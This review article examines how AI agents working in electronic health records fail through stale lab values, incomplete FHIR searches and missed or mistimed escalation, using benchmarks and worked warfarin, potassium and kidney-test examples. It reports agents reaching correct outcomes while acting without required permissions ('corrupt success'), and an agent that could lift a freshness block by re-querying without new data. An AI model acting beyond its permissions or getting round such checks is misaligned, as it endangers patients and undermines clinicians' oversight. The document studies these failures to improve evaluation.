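# Stale data, mistimed escalation and incomplete retrieval: how AI agents in clinical workflows fail along the way to a plausible recommendation

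## How a clinical agent reaches a recommendation and where the path can fail

A clinical AI agent is a language model that works on a patient's case in steps. It searches the patient's record and uses what it finds to choose its next step, continuing until it gives advice, places an order or hands the case to a clinician. In a short review, Ardic (2026) lists diagnostic support, workflow automation, patient communication and evidence synthesis as the promising uses.

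Suppose a clinician asks two agents whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, needs a different dose. The answer depends largely on the INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots. Most patients on warfarin should have an INR between 2 and 3, and a higher value means a greater risk of bleeding. Agent A reads this morning's INR of 2.4 and checks every prescription in the chart. Agent B reads an INR of 2.5 from three weeks ago and checks only the notes of the clinic that manages the warfarin. Both sensibly advise keeping the dose and testing again in a week.

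That advice is the endpoint: the final answer, recommendation or order, judged without regard to how the agent reached it. The trajectory is the whole sequence of searches, readings, decisions and actions that came before it and includes it. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write a trajectory as

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

where s is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, a is the action the agent picks, and m holds notes such as the time of the step and the source of the evidence. Agents A and B share an endpoint. Their trajectories differ in a, because B ran fewer searches, and in m, where the date of the old INR would appear.

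### The loop inside a patient's record

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's digital record of a patient, with test results, diagnoses, orders and notes. Software can request those records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and interface that most commercial EHR vendors support. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black et al., 2025) simulates a FHIR record using de-identified data from 100 Stanford patients, and its set-up shows the agent's loop in its simplest form.

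The agent starts with a clinician's instruction. One instruction used by Jiang and colleagues asks for the patient's last haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, and for a new test if the result is more than a year old. The hospital's system administrators supply information the model cannot guess, such as the current time and the code for the test. In each round, the agent can send a search, send an order or a new chart entry, or finish and report to the clinician. If it sends a search, the server's raw response goes back into the model's input. Jiang and colleagues allowed eight rounds.

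After each response, the agent interprets it before making its next move, judging whether the value is the latest, what unit it is in, and whether it crosses a threshold. Nobody sees this step unless the agent writes it down. On a ward, the loop would often also end with a handover to a clinician and a note in the chart.

Each of these steps can go wrong in its own way. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search records, sorts faulty episodes into four categories:

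- tool-use errors, such as failing to reach a result or stopping too soon
- query-logic errors, such as tying a search to the wrong patient, visit or period
- clinical misinterpretation, such as misreading a laboratory measurement
- reporting errors, such as leaving out a required result that the agent had in fact seen

Four FHIR record types matter most here. An Observation holds a measurement, such as a laboratory result or a blood pressure. HL7, which publishes FHIR, gives it two times: "effective", the clinically relevant time, and "issued", when this version became available. A laboratory may issue an amended result today for a sample from last week, so an agent that sorts by issue time can mistake an old sample for a new one.

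An Encounter is a visit or a stay. According to HL7's *Resource Encounter*, organisations differ substantially in what they count as one. Some open a new Encounter each time a practitioner visits the patient during an admission, and others record the whole admission as a single Encounter. A search restricted to the current Encounter could therefore return records from a full hospital stay at one organisation and from only one bedside visit at another.

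A MedicationRequest is an order for a drug with instructions for its use. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* assigns dispensing and administration to separate record types, so the order does not prove that the patient took the drug. A ServiceRequest is a request for a test, a procedure or a specialist's opinion, and HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest* includes a priority field with the values routine, urgent, asap and stat. An agent can hand over a case with a ServiceRequest, and the priority field then records how urgent the agent rated it.

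### Four failures and how one leads to the next

Escalation means handing a case to a human clinician as urgently as the risk requires. Two of the failures below concern escalation, and two concern the information the agent uses.

- Stale data is information that was correct at the time of recording but no longer describes the patient well enough for the decision at hand. An INR from three weeks ago is stale for a dosing decision if the patient has since started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin.
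- Incomplete retrieval is a search that leaves out records the decision needs, although they exist in the chart. An agent reads the warfarin clinic's notes and never finds the antibiotic that an urgent-care doctor prescribed on Friday.
- Missed escalation means that the agent keeps a case that needed a clinician. A patient on warfarin reports black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, and the agent replies with advice about diet.
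- Mistimed escalation is a handover or alert that comes too late to help, or so early or so often that it is not useful. The clinic learns of an INR of 6 the morning after the patient has bled, or it gets a page for every reading of 3.1.

Whether a value is stale depends on its use as well as its age. The three-week-old INR would be fine in a summary of the past year. Each kind of decision has a freshness limit, the greatest age at which data may still be used for it. In the A1c task, the clinician's instruction set the limit at one year. Often nobody specifies a limit, and the agent has to supply it.

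Deciding when to escalate involves a similar judgement. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a hypothetical agent that monitors INR values, notifies a clinician immediately of critical ones and leaves borderline ones for a scheduled review. They warn that such an agent could cause alert fatigue if it reports too much, or miss emergencies if its thresholds are wrong. They also count a correct diagnosis as a task failure if the agent does not inform the relevant clinician.

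One failure can lead to another. Suppose the same patient's record also includes the Friday visit, with its antibiotic prescription and a new INR of 4.8. Agent B searches only the warfarin clinic's Encounters, so it retrieves neither the prescription nor the new result. The newest value it has is the old 2.5, which it treats as current. Since 2.5 is in range, there seems to be no reason to call anyone. The agent again recommends keeping the dose and retesting in a week. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, describe in general terms how missing or outdated results lead to wrong assumptions about a patient's current status.

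Only the search failed. The agent's later steps were sensible given the information it had, and a reviewer would agree that an INR of 2.5 does not call for a handover. A freshness limit of a few days would still have stopped agent B, even without any knowledge of the Friday visit, but it would also stop the agent for stable patients, who would then need another blood test. Delays in escalation can also make data stale. If a handover sits unread for half a day, the values in it go stale before the clinician opens it.

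### Judging the endpoint and judging the path

Scoring only the final recommendation can miss errors in how an agent reached it, although this method takes few resources, can be automated, and assesses the part that reaches the patient. Suppose that in 90 of 100 warfarin patients the INR has stayed in range since the last test, so the old and new values lead to the same advice. An agent that always reads the old value scores 90 per cent. It fails the ten patients whose INR has changed, and testing is meant to detect such changes.

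Correct answers are weak evidence that an agent searches carefully. If a careful agent is always right and a careless one is right nine times in ten, a single correct answer favours "careful" over "careless" by only about 1.1 to 1, and ten in a row by about 2.9 to 1. A right answer reached by luck is therefore little evidence of how the agent will handle the next patient, which is why Mirto and colleagues locate the clinical failure in the trajectory. Checking the agent's search log would settle whether it was careful. Mantravadi and colleagues concede that their own benchmark's exact-match scoring cannot distinguish a sound search from one with a wrong time filter that happens to return the right value. In tests on simulated charts, agents have given right answers after incomplete searches.

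The most direct clinical measurement comes from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed 300 cases checkpoint by checkpoint: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified American hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark, ASCENT. At each checkpoint an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and where the patient should go. Clinicians rated a sample of complete trajectories, scoring the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The main measure is

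Σ(E × U) / ΣE

where E is 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and U is 1 if at least one decision before the last checkpoint carried moderate or severe potential harm. It gives the share of "right" cases that took an unsafe route. That share was 55.2 per cent at the Chinese hospital, 76.2 per cent on MIMIC-IV and 39.6 per cent on ASCENT. The failure that physicians marked most often was the omission of a time-critical action.

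The hospital figure pools strong and weak systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary model in the audit, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 per cent of hospital trajectories, but 35.2 per cent of those included a potentially unsafe decision. Data rules prevented the team from running it on MIMIC-IV, so the 76.2 per cent comes from smaller models that the team ran itself. The systems were given their evidence and did not have to search for it, so the audit tests decisions along the way but hardly tests retrieval. Harm here means potential harm as judged by clinicians, who disagree about it. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These limitations make the exact size of the gap between endpoint and route uncertain, but the gap is too large for them to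 explain away.

Agents also break rules on the way to correct outcomes in work outside clinical decision-making. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a walker for someone with two insurers. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28 per cent) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The ranking of models can also depend on the measure used. Kimi K3 reached all outcomes slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (61.7 against 60.3 per cent) but passed every check far less often (36.9 against 49.6 per cent). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) classes about 27 per cent of GPT-5's successes in customer-service tasks as "corrupt success", meaning a correct end state reached through violations.

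A serious objection to checking an agent's steps is that a sound recommendation can be reached in more than one way. Good clinicians open charts in different orders, and two of them may treat the same patient differently and both be right. Agent A could have read the prescriptions before the INR, and a check that required one fixed sequence would have failed it without good reason. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automatic checker found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score (83 per cent). But one frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which need not change the result, so a hospital could not rely on such a count as a measure of safety.

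The better designs check whether conditions are met and let the agent work in any order. Vasudevan and colleagues accept alternative end states and check only whether the agent had permission for each protected action, had a confirmed source for each fact, and did anything prohibited. *EHR-RobustGym* accepts any database query equivalent to the reference. Chen and colleagues told their automated judge to accept defensible alternatives and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. For the warfarin patient, such a check would require the agent to read, in any order, an INR within the freshness limit and the active prescriptions from every Encounter before giving any advice on dose. Someone still has to decide which conditions to require, and the clinicians' low agreement on harm suggests that this will be the hard part.

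### What each kind of evidence can show

The warfarin patient is a constructed example. Such an example can show that a failure is possible, how it unfolds, and which check would have stopped it, but not how often it happens, because the author chose to include the failure. Mirto and colleagues label their step-by-step cases "not empirical evidence", and Dinc and Ardic present theirs as illustrations.

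A synthetic benchmark also lets researchers count failures. The builder knows the right answer and which records lead to it, can run many models on the same task, and can plant a fault. Benchmarks described as synthetic vary widely. Jiang and colleagues used real patients' data in a simulated server, while Vasudevan and colleagues kept the structure of real cases and invented the details. In either setting, nothing happens to a patient. When an agent placed an order in MedAgentBench, the software checked the format and reported success, but the order never entered the record.

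Replaying real patients' records includes the gaps and delays of real care, but the records are fixed. If the agent asks for a test that the clinicians never did, no result comes back, as in the audit by Chen and colleagues. If it recommends a treatment nobody gave, the patient's recorded course does not change. Replay can therefore show what an agent would have advised and when, but not how that advice would have affected the patient.

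Only live use shows whether clinicians read the advice and act on it, how many alerts they tolerate, and how patients fare. But missed escalations go undetected unless someone also reviews the cases the agent did not escalate, and it is hard to tell what the agent changed without a comparison group.

Live use therefore gives the strongest evidence of how often patients come to harm, followed by replay, simulation and then constructed examples. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly give more weight to prospective, randomised and implementation studies than to retrospective ones. But a simulated record can be more informative than a ward about how a failure works, because its builder knows exactly which result the agent missed.

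The weaker kinds of evidence on clinical agents are generally the more common. Ardic finds that most research on these agents is technical validation, proof of concept and conceptual work, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. Of the 262 publications on agent validation that Mirto and colleagues coded, across all fields, 175 used a simulated environment, 54 used a real one, and 190 involved no human at all. The lack of human involvement matters particularly for escalation, which needs a person to receive it.

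## A worked case: advice after surgery based on an old kidney test

Mirto and colleagues invented a short episode to illustrate how a clinical agent can fail through stale data, a missed escalation and a late handover. The episode does not come from a hospital report or an agent's output, and its time limits are example values. For each step, they give the defect, the check that would catch it and what that check would do.

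The setting is nursing support after an operation. At the first step, t0, a patient reports a new symptom. Mirto and colleagues don't specify the symptom, the operation or the drug that comes up later. At t1 the agent retrieves the chart, which includes a renal panel (a set of blood tests of kidney function). The most important value here is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Kidney function matters for medication because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys and some, such as ibuprofen, can injure them. The panel is 105 minutes old, but the policy in the example requires one no more than 60 minutes old for decisions about medication.

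| Step | What the agent does | Defect | Check that fires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Opens a session after the patient's message | None | None | None |
| t1 | Retrieves the chart and a renal panel 105 minutes old | The panel exceeds the 60-minute limit | Freshness check | Block until refresh |
| t2 | Classifies the symptom as routine discomfort | The same message in other words gets a different classification | Consistency check on repeated runs | Flag |
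| t3 | Drafts advice to adjust medication and calls nobody | The possible causes of the symptom call for a clinician | Escalation rule | Escalate |
| t4 | Logs the episode as resolved | The log does not link the advice to the chart data behind it | Completeness audit | Flag |
| t5 | Puts a follow-up task in the nursing queue at low priority | The task misses the shift handover | Handover-delay monitor | Escalate |

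A block stops the agent, and a flag marks the step for review. Each of the five checks stands for one of the five dimensions into which Mirto and colleagues divide the validation of agents:

- temporal: whether the evidence still holds
- behavioural: whether the agent acts competently and consistently
- safety: whether it stays within acceptable risk
- regulatory: whether an outsider can reconstruct what it did
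- multi-agent: whether agents, software and staff work together

An episode with exactly one defect per dimension is tidier than anything a ward is likely to produce.

If the block at t1 holds, the later steps never happen. Mirto and colleagues say that the rows for those steps show what would follow if nobody enforced the block. They also point out that the failure to escalate at t3 would occur even with a fresh panel. If the blood sample had been only 20 minutes old, the freshness check would pass, and the agent would still mistake the symptom for routine discomfort and advise the patient without telling a nurse. The freshness check therefore stops this episode only because the panel happens to be old. In a parallel example about industrial machinery, by contrast, the outdated data does cause the unsafe recommendation.

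The block could even do harm by delaying escalation. If it notified nobody, a patient with a new symptom after surgery would wait while the agent waited for data. It would be safer to withhold the medication advice and pass the symptom to a nurse at the same time. A nurse would have to spend time on every case in which a stale panel coincides with a symptom, but a new symptom after surgery probably deserves a nurse's attention anyway.

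The other checks have drawbacks too. The consistency check at t2 needs at least one extra run of the agent on a reworded message, and a disagreement between the runs does not show which is right. The escalation rule at t3 needs a list of situations that always go to a clinician, and a long list would overwhelm the ward with escalations. The audit at t4 takes little effort, since software can block the closing of an episode until the log identifies the records used, but it mainly helps whoever reviews the case afterwards. The monitor at t5 helps this patient only if it compares the task's place in the queue with the time of the shift change before that change happens. Mirto and colleagues did not build or run any of these monitors, though other teams have built and tested checks on agents' data and steps.

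### How much of the trace rests on evidence

Mirto and colleagues sort the claims in their examples into four classes: observed in earlier studies, supported by the literature as a mechanism, constructed by them, and illustrative. The only claim they class as observed in the medical case is that language models can give patients unsafe answers or fail to send them to a clinician. It comes from a study by Draelos and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed single chatbot answers to patients' questions. The study did not involve an agent or a chart.

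The change of classification at t2 is invented, though it builds on the documented sensitivity of language models to wording. The old renal panel is also invented. Mirto and colleagues note that Draelos and colleagues reported nothing like it, and they list the support for the 60-minute limit as "None; example values only". The stale-data step, which triggers the first check in the trace, therefore has less evidence behind it than the missing escalation.

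Few researchers have made such problems their main subject. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 14 (5.3 per cent) had temporal validity as their main concern, against 105 for behaviour. The number was 10 under a second reviewer's labels and 15 after reconciliation, and temporal work was the smallest group each time. The count of 14 overstates the attention to old laboratory results, because "temporal" covers any way in which evidence for a system's safety can expire, including model updates and changes to the agent's tools. Mirto and colleagues did not count papers on the age of data separately.

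The count doesn't measure the quality of the published research, and one reviewer did all the screening. It stops at March 2026, and at least two systems that deal directly with the age of clinical data have appeared since.

### One blood sample, three ages

The measure behind the block at t1 is the evidence freshness interval (EFI), which Mirto and colleagues define as the time since the last refresh of a data source used in a decision. As a formula,

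EFI = t_decision − t_source

and the check blocks the decision if the EFI exceeds the limit. The difficulty lies in t_source. The definition counts from the "last refresh" and from the source's "timestamp", while the accompanying note on how to apply it counts from "source creation". For a laboratory result these can be different moments.

Suppose a nurse draws the patient's blood at 06:00, the laboratory releases the result at 07:10, and the agent retrieves it and decides at 07:45.

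| Age counted from | Start | Age at 07:45 | 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood draw | 06:00 | 105 minutes | Blocks |
| Release of the result | 07:10 | 35 minutes | Allows |
| Retrieval by the agent | 07:45 | 0 minutes | Allows |

The patient and the creatinine value are the same in every row. Only the first clock, which starts at the blood draw, measures the age that matters for the decision, because the result reflects kidney function at 06:00 however long the laboratory took. A FHIR record stores the draw time as "effective" and the release time as "issued". The retrieval time records when the agent acted, so it belongs in the agent's log.

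The three clocks nearly agree for a bedside monitor that sends a reading every few seconds. Mirto and colleagues' definition does not specify which clock to use, perhaps because it is a single definition for laboratory panels, sensor readings and retrieved documents, so a hospital that adopts the measure has to choose one.

The retrieval clock is the most dangerous of the three because the agent can reset it. The outcome at t1 is a block "pending refresh". If the software counts another query as a refresh, the agent repeats its search at 07:46 and the server returns the same 06:00 sample. The age on the retrieval clock falls to zero and the block lifts, although there is no new information about the patient. If no newer sample exists, only a new blood draw can provide fresher data.

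An agent that keeps notes can make the same mistake without running a query, by copying yesterday's values into today's summary. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes an intensive-care agent that maintains a digest of each organ's state. Its prompt includes a warning that a digest "is an interpretation, not a new measurement" and that copying old observations must not refresh its timestamp. Because a model can fail to follow such an instruction, software that stores the time of the blood draw with the value and copies both together would be more reliable, and it requires one extra field.

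Repeating the search does help when a newer result exists. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep track of long patient histories, using 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 patients from MIMIC-IV. One question asked for a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long the blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three of the systems answered 102.8 seconds, a real value from earlier in the same admission. Outdated evidence was the largest class of error in seven of the eight systems analysed.

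As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose storing with each fact when the event happened, when the result became available, and the interval over which it is valid. When they removed validity handling from their system, accuracy on questions that combine several dates fell from 93.5 to 71.7 per cent. There were only 46 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the test did not involve treatment decisions.

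An agent therefore has to establish that no later result exists and that the latest one is recent enough. It needs to check for later results just before the decision, using a search sorted by when the blood was drawn, which takes almost no time. Getting a recent enough result can require another blood draw.

### What a 60-minute limit would do on a ward

Suppose the ward draws blood once a day, at 06:00. If the laboratory reported instantly, a 60-minute limit counted from the draw would let the agent decide between 06:00 and 07:00 and block it for the other 23 hours. In the example, though, the result is already 70 minutes old when it arrives at 07:10, so the limit blocks the agent all day. Ordering another sample would not help, because that result would also arrive 70 minutes old. Counting from the release of the result would let the agent decide between 07:10 and 08:10, but it would ignore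 the 70 minutes between the draw and the release.

More generally, let L be the limit counted from the draw, d the laboratory delay and P the time between draws. The share of the time in which the agent may act is

(L − d) / P

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. With d at 70 minutes and one draw a day, a 12-hour limit lets the agent act 45 per cent of the time and a 24-hour limit 95 per cent. To avoid blocking altogether, the limit has to be 25 hours and 10 minutes, the age of the last result at the moment the next one arrives.

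One draw a day is, if anything, a generous assumption. *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients* (Colacci, Loffler and colleagues, 2026) covers 526,881 stays on general medicine units in 18 Ontario hospitals, excluding intensive care and each patient's first 24 hours. The median was 0.8 draws a day. At that rate, evenly spaced draws would be 30 hours apart, and even a 24-hour limit would block the agent about a quarter of the time. About 30 per cent of draws were between 4 and 7 in the morning, but the share ranged from 7 to 69 per cent between hospitals, so the 06:00 draw in the example is realistic in some hospitals and unusual in others.

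Testing frequency varies among surgical patients. *Renal safety of intraoperative local vancomycin powder application in orthopedic surgery*, a small retrospective study, reported a median of one day from surgery to the first creatinine measurement and three days to the second. Under a 60-minute limit, an agent would almost never be allowed to give such patients advice about medication.

A ward could respond by drawing more blood, but that takes staff time and disturbs patients. Colacci and colleagues studied the early draws because these draws wake patients, which earlier work associates with delirium. Staff could also override the block. If a check blocks nearly every request, people will probably learn to dismiss it, and may then do so for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

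A fixed limit does have advantages. Software can apply it without understanding the patient, so it does not depend on the judgement of the model it is supposed to check. It works even if nobody knows what the agent has missed, as with the warfarin patient's Friday visit. It is also easy to audit. Mirto and colleagues trace the 60-minute rule from the hazard it addresses, through a test scenario and a monitor, to a claim that a reviewer can check against the logs: "Medication advice is issued only on evidence within 60 minutes". A reviewer could not check a rule such as "use recent enough data" in this way. The case against the limit in the trace is therefore mostly about setting it at 60 minutes and using one number for everything.

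### When a recent value misleads and an old one is needed

Mirto and colleagues want limits specific to each claim, because a recent source can be wrong and an old one, such as unchanging demographic data, can remain valid. Both problems can arise with a single test, as they do with creatinine.

According to *Acute kidney injury 2016*, creatinine may take 24 to 36 hours to rise after a definite kidney injury, because its half-life in the blood lengthens from 4 hours to between 24 and 72 hours when filtration falls. If something harmed the patient's kidneys at 05:00, the 06:00 sample would probably look normal, and so would a new one at 07:45. The agent would pass a strict freshness check and still be wrong about the kidneys.

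Fluids can also hide a kidney injury by diluting the creatinine in the blood. *Combining creatinine and volume kinetics identifies missed cases of acute kidney injury*, a study of patients after cardiac arrest, advises against measuring creatinine for an hour after a fluid bolus, a large amount of fluid given quickly. If a freshness check prompted a new sample straight after a bolus, the result could be more misleading than the one it replaced. A rule for tests like this may need to set a minimum wait after certain events as well as a maximum age for results.

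Diagnosis also depends on old values. Doctors recognise acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, largely by a rise in creatinine from an earlier value. The trial protocol *Risk of Acute Kidney Injury in Patients Randomized* defines it as an increase of at least 26.5 micromoles per litre in the first 48 hours after heart surgery, or of at least 50 per cent in the first seven days. The baseline may be up to 30 days old. KDIGO, an organisation that publishes guidelines on kidney disease, calls in its 2026 draft guideline for a baseline creatinine in every patient with suspected or confirmed acute kidney injury. A filter that removed every value older than 60 minutes would prevent the agent from detecting a rise. The limit has to apply only to the value used for the patient's current state, not to the baseline.

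### Limits that vary with the test, the patient and the decision

One way to set limits by type of data is to let the weight of a fact fade with age. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, give each fact a validity of

V = q · e^(−βΔt)

where q is the reliability of the source, Δt is the age of the fact, and β is how fast that type of fact fades. If the validity of any fact in the agent's reasoning drops below a threshold γ, the system declines to answer and states which data someone must acquire again. The formula implies a freshness limit of ln(q/γ)/β. Take a test that loses half its validity in 24 hours, from a fully reliable source. A decision that tolerates a validity of 0.5 may use a result up to 24 hours old, and one that demands 0.9 may use it for about 3 hours 40 minutes. The test sets β and the stakes of the decision set γ.

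Syed and colleagues derive β from a model in which the true value fluctuates around a stable level and tends to return to it. β is twice the rate at which the value returns, because a faster return makes an old reading less useful for estimating the current value. Blood type never changes, so its β is zero. The model suits stable patients, but after a kidney injury creatinine climbs away from its usual level. A β estimated from stable patients would therefore let the agent rely on old results for too long in the very patients who are at risk.

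The clinical evidence for the idea is limited. On records of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, the best β was 0 for diagnoses, 0.001 for vital signs and prescriptions, and 0.05 for laboratory results. Syed and colleagues find this order clinically intuitive, but blood pressure can change within minutes, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest a β of about 5 for vital signs. They chose the rates that best retrieved the right record, not those that led to the safest decisions, so a ward should not use them to set limits on how old data can be.

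Their tests on questions about news articles better show the limits of using age alone. Preferring the newest article lowered accuracy from 45.0 to 38.1 per cent. In a second test, a score based on the age of the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.479, where 0.5 is chance). All the passages in that test were already relevant to the question, so age could add little. Even so, the result fits Mirto and colleagues' warning that fresh evidence is not necessarily valid.

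The patient's condition matters as much as the test. *Risk of Acute Kidney Injury in Patients Randomized* cites an earlier study of 1,219 heart-surgery patients, of whom 15 per cent developed acute kidney injury. About 14 per cent of those cases appeared within hours of the operation, 39 per cent on day 1, 39 per cent on day 2 and 9 per cent on day 3. Yesterday's creatinine is therefore weak reassurance on day 2 but much better on day 6, provided nothing else has happened.

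That proviso suggests a limit based on events. In *A modified Delphi process to identify process of care indicators*, a consensus exercise on preventing kidney injury after major surgery, 26 of 30 experts supported measuring creatinine daily, and 29 of 30 supported monitoring it after prescribing a drug that can harm the kidneys. Daily measurement limits a result's age to about a day, while monitoring after a prescription depends on what has happened to the patient since the last sample.

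For the patient in the trace, the usefulness of the 06:00 panel depends on whether the symptom began before or after it. If the symptom began at 07:00, the panel predates the change that the agent has to judge, and it would be stale whether it was 65 or 105 minutes old. If the symptom began the evening before and the patient is otherwise stable, the panel is probably as good as any the ward will have that day. To apply an event rule, the agent has to ask the patient when the symptom started. The rule also depends on complete retrieval, since the agent can apply it only to events that it has found.

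How recent a creatinine result must be also depends on the decision. Starting a drug that can harm the kidneys requires a recent one, but an agent can advise a patient to keep the wound dry without any creatinine result. When a result is too old for the decision, the agent could also send the case to a clinician and show the value and the time of the draw. On a ward with one draw a day, clinicians prescribe all afternoon from the morning's results, and they can tell when a patient needs a new draw.

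Mirto and colleagues recommend deriving the limits from a hazard analysis, then testing them on replayed or simulated episodes for both unnecessary blocks and stale data that got through. In a replay, a hospital could take pairs of results drawn a few hours apart and count how often the second would have changed the decision. But clinicians repeat a test early mostly in patients who worry them, so these pairs would overstate how quickly results go stale in other patients. A limit based on them would block the agent more often than it should.

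## Using the wrong or outdated laboratory value: MedAgentBench and ART

A freshness limit helps only if the agent applies it to the right result. An agent that reads January's potassium when this morning's is in the chart can reason correctly and still get the dose wrong. MedAgentBench, the simulated record that Jiang and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tests whether agents can find the right value, place orders and chart. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks from ten templates, so the same instruction recurs for different patients. Some tasks need a single lookup. In a longer one, the agent finds the latest potassium result, orders oral potassium if it is low, and books a blood test for 8 the next morning. The dose is calculated directly from that result, at 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5.

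### Scores on MedAgentBench since 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model that Jiang and colleagues tested, completed 69.7 per cent of the tasks. The newest published scores, from July 2026, are much higher. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared a healthcare model they had trained, also called Cura 1T, with four general models.

In the earlier *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues instead took an existing model, GPT-4.1, and redesigned the agent around it. The original agent had to write its own web requests and often got the format wrong. The new one had ready-made search tools, a calculator and a prompt that told it to plan before acting.

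| Model | Tasks completed | Access to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | Web requests written by the model |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | Search tools and calculator |
| GPT-4.1 with notes on past mistakes | 98.0% | Search tools and calculator |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | Functions to read, write and finish |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | Functions to read, write and finish |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | Functions to read, write and finish |
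| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | Functions to read, write and finish |
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | Functions to read, write and finish |

Cura 1T leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about one task in 300. Chen, Qi and colleagues did not train on the benchmark's tasks, but they used its scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, which favours their own model. The result for GPT-4.1 is more interesting because it is an older model than GPT-5.5 and still scored slightly higher. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is loose, but the tools probably account for a good part of the progress since 2025.

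The 98 per cent may not reflect better searching alone. After a failed task, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues' agent wrote itself a short correction based on the instruction, its own output and the expected answer. Some corrections clarified what the instruction meant. For example, the instruction in the A1c task doesn't say what to do when the chart has no A1c result, and the agent learned that the benchmark's scoring program requires an order. Learning this helps on the benchmark, and a hospital could teach an agent its own conventions in the same way, but it doesn't make the agent better at searching. The agent completed 88.7 per cent of 300 new tasks.

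Chen, Qi and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 mostly failed on this benchmark when writing to the record: it chose the right action, but the server rejected the order because of a missing field or a wrong code. Wrong values are therefore no longer the main problem, at least for this model. Someone can see and correct a rejected order, but the server will accept a valid order for the wrong dose based on an old potassium value.

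MedAgentBench also gives the agent a lot of help through its instructions, which Chen, Postelnik and colleagues call "often overly explicit". They point out that clinicians tend to give short instructions that leave the conditions unstated. A score of 94 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a request like "check her potassium".

### How a search returns the wrong value

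Suppose it is 09:00 on 10 March and a patient has three potassium results: 4.1 mEq/L from 12 January, 3.4 from 8 March and 3.1 from 06:00 today. Under the dosing rule in MedAgentBench, today's value calls for 40 mEq of potassium, the one from 8 March for 10 mEq, and January's for none. The agent sends this search:

```
GET /Observation?patient=P17&code=K
```

The search names the patient and the test but no order for the results, so the server may return them in any order. If the oldest comes first and the agent reads the top line, it finds a normal 4.1 and orders nothing. On a server that happens to put the newest first, the same search gives the right dose. Mantravadi and colleagues examined failed runs on MedAgentBench and attributed many wrong values to searches of this kind. The corrected form is:

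```
GET /Observation?patient=P17&code=K&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

Here "date" means the "effective" time, not the "issued" time. The minus sign puts the newest first, and the last part limits the response to one result. The FHIR specification, quoted in the developer discussion *Server Sort Support?* (2020), describes this combination as a way to get only the latest match. It works because, as HL7 specifies, a server filters the results, then sorts them, then divides them into pages.

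Not every server follows the current rules for sorting. Heckmann (2019), in *Sort order syntax?*, reported that a public test server still used an older sort syntax and returned an error for the current one. An error at least alerts the agent, but if a server silently ignored the sort instruction, the corrected search would return one arbitrary result with no sign that others exist. Requesting the newest ten or so results and having software compare their dates would be safer, though it would give the model a little more text to read.

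A time filter can exclude the right value. Suppose the agent takes "recent" to mean the last two hours and limits its search to that period. Today's potassium is three hours old, so the server returns an empty list. Mantravadi and colleagues describe runs in which the agent reported no recent potassium although the chart contained valid results. They suspect that time filters or incomplete queries caused the error.

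Filters can also include records they should exclude. In an example from *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about FHIR records, GPT-4.1-nano had to find when a patient was last prescribed an intravenous drug "until last year". The date in the record was a day in September 2137, because the data set shifts dates to protect patients' identities. The model's query was correct except for its cut-off date, so it returned a prescription from that same day instead of the right one, from December 2136.

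To find the latest value, the agent doesn't need a time filter. It can retrieve the newest result, whatever its age, and then apply the freshness limit. This also lets it distinguish a patient whose last potassium result was yesterday from one who has never been tested. That difference matters clinically, but a two-hour filter returns an empty list for both.

An agent can also miss values when a server splits search results into pages. HAPI FHIR's *Paging Responses*, documentation for a widely used FHIR server, gives the example of a search with 500 matches that returns the first 20 and a link to the next 20. If the agent treats those 20 as the whole list and the results are unsorted, it may miss the latest value. Sorting the results newest first solves this, but an average or a count still requires every page.

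In their test, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues capped the agent's searches at 200 results to limit the amount of text, while the scoring program could request up to 5,000. They acknowledge that some of the agent's errors may come from this cap rather than from its reasoning.

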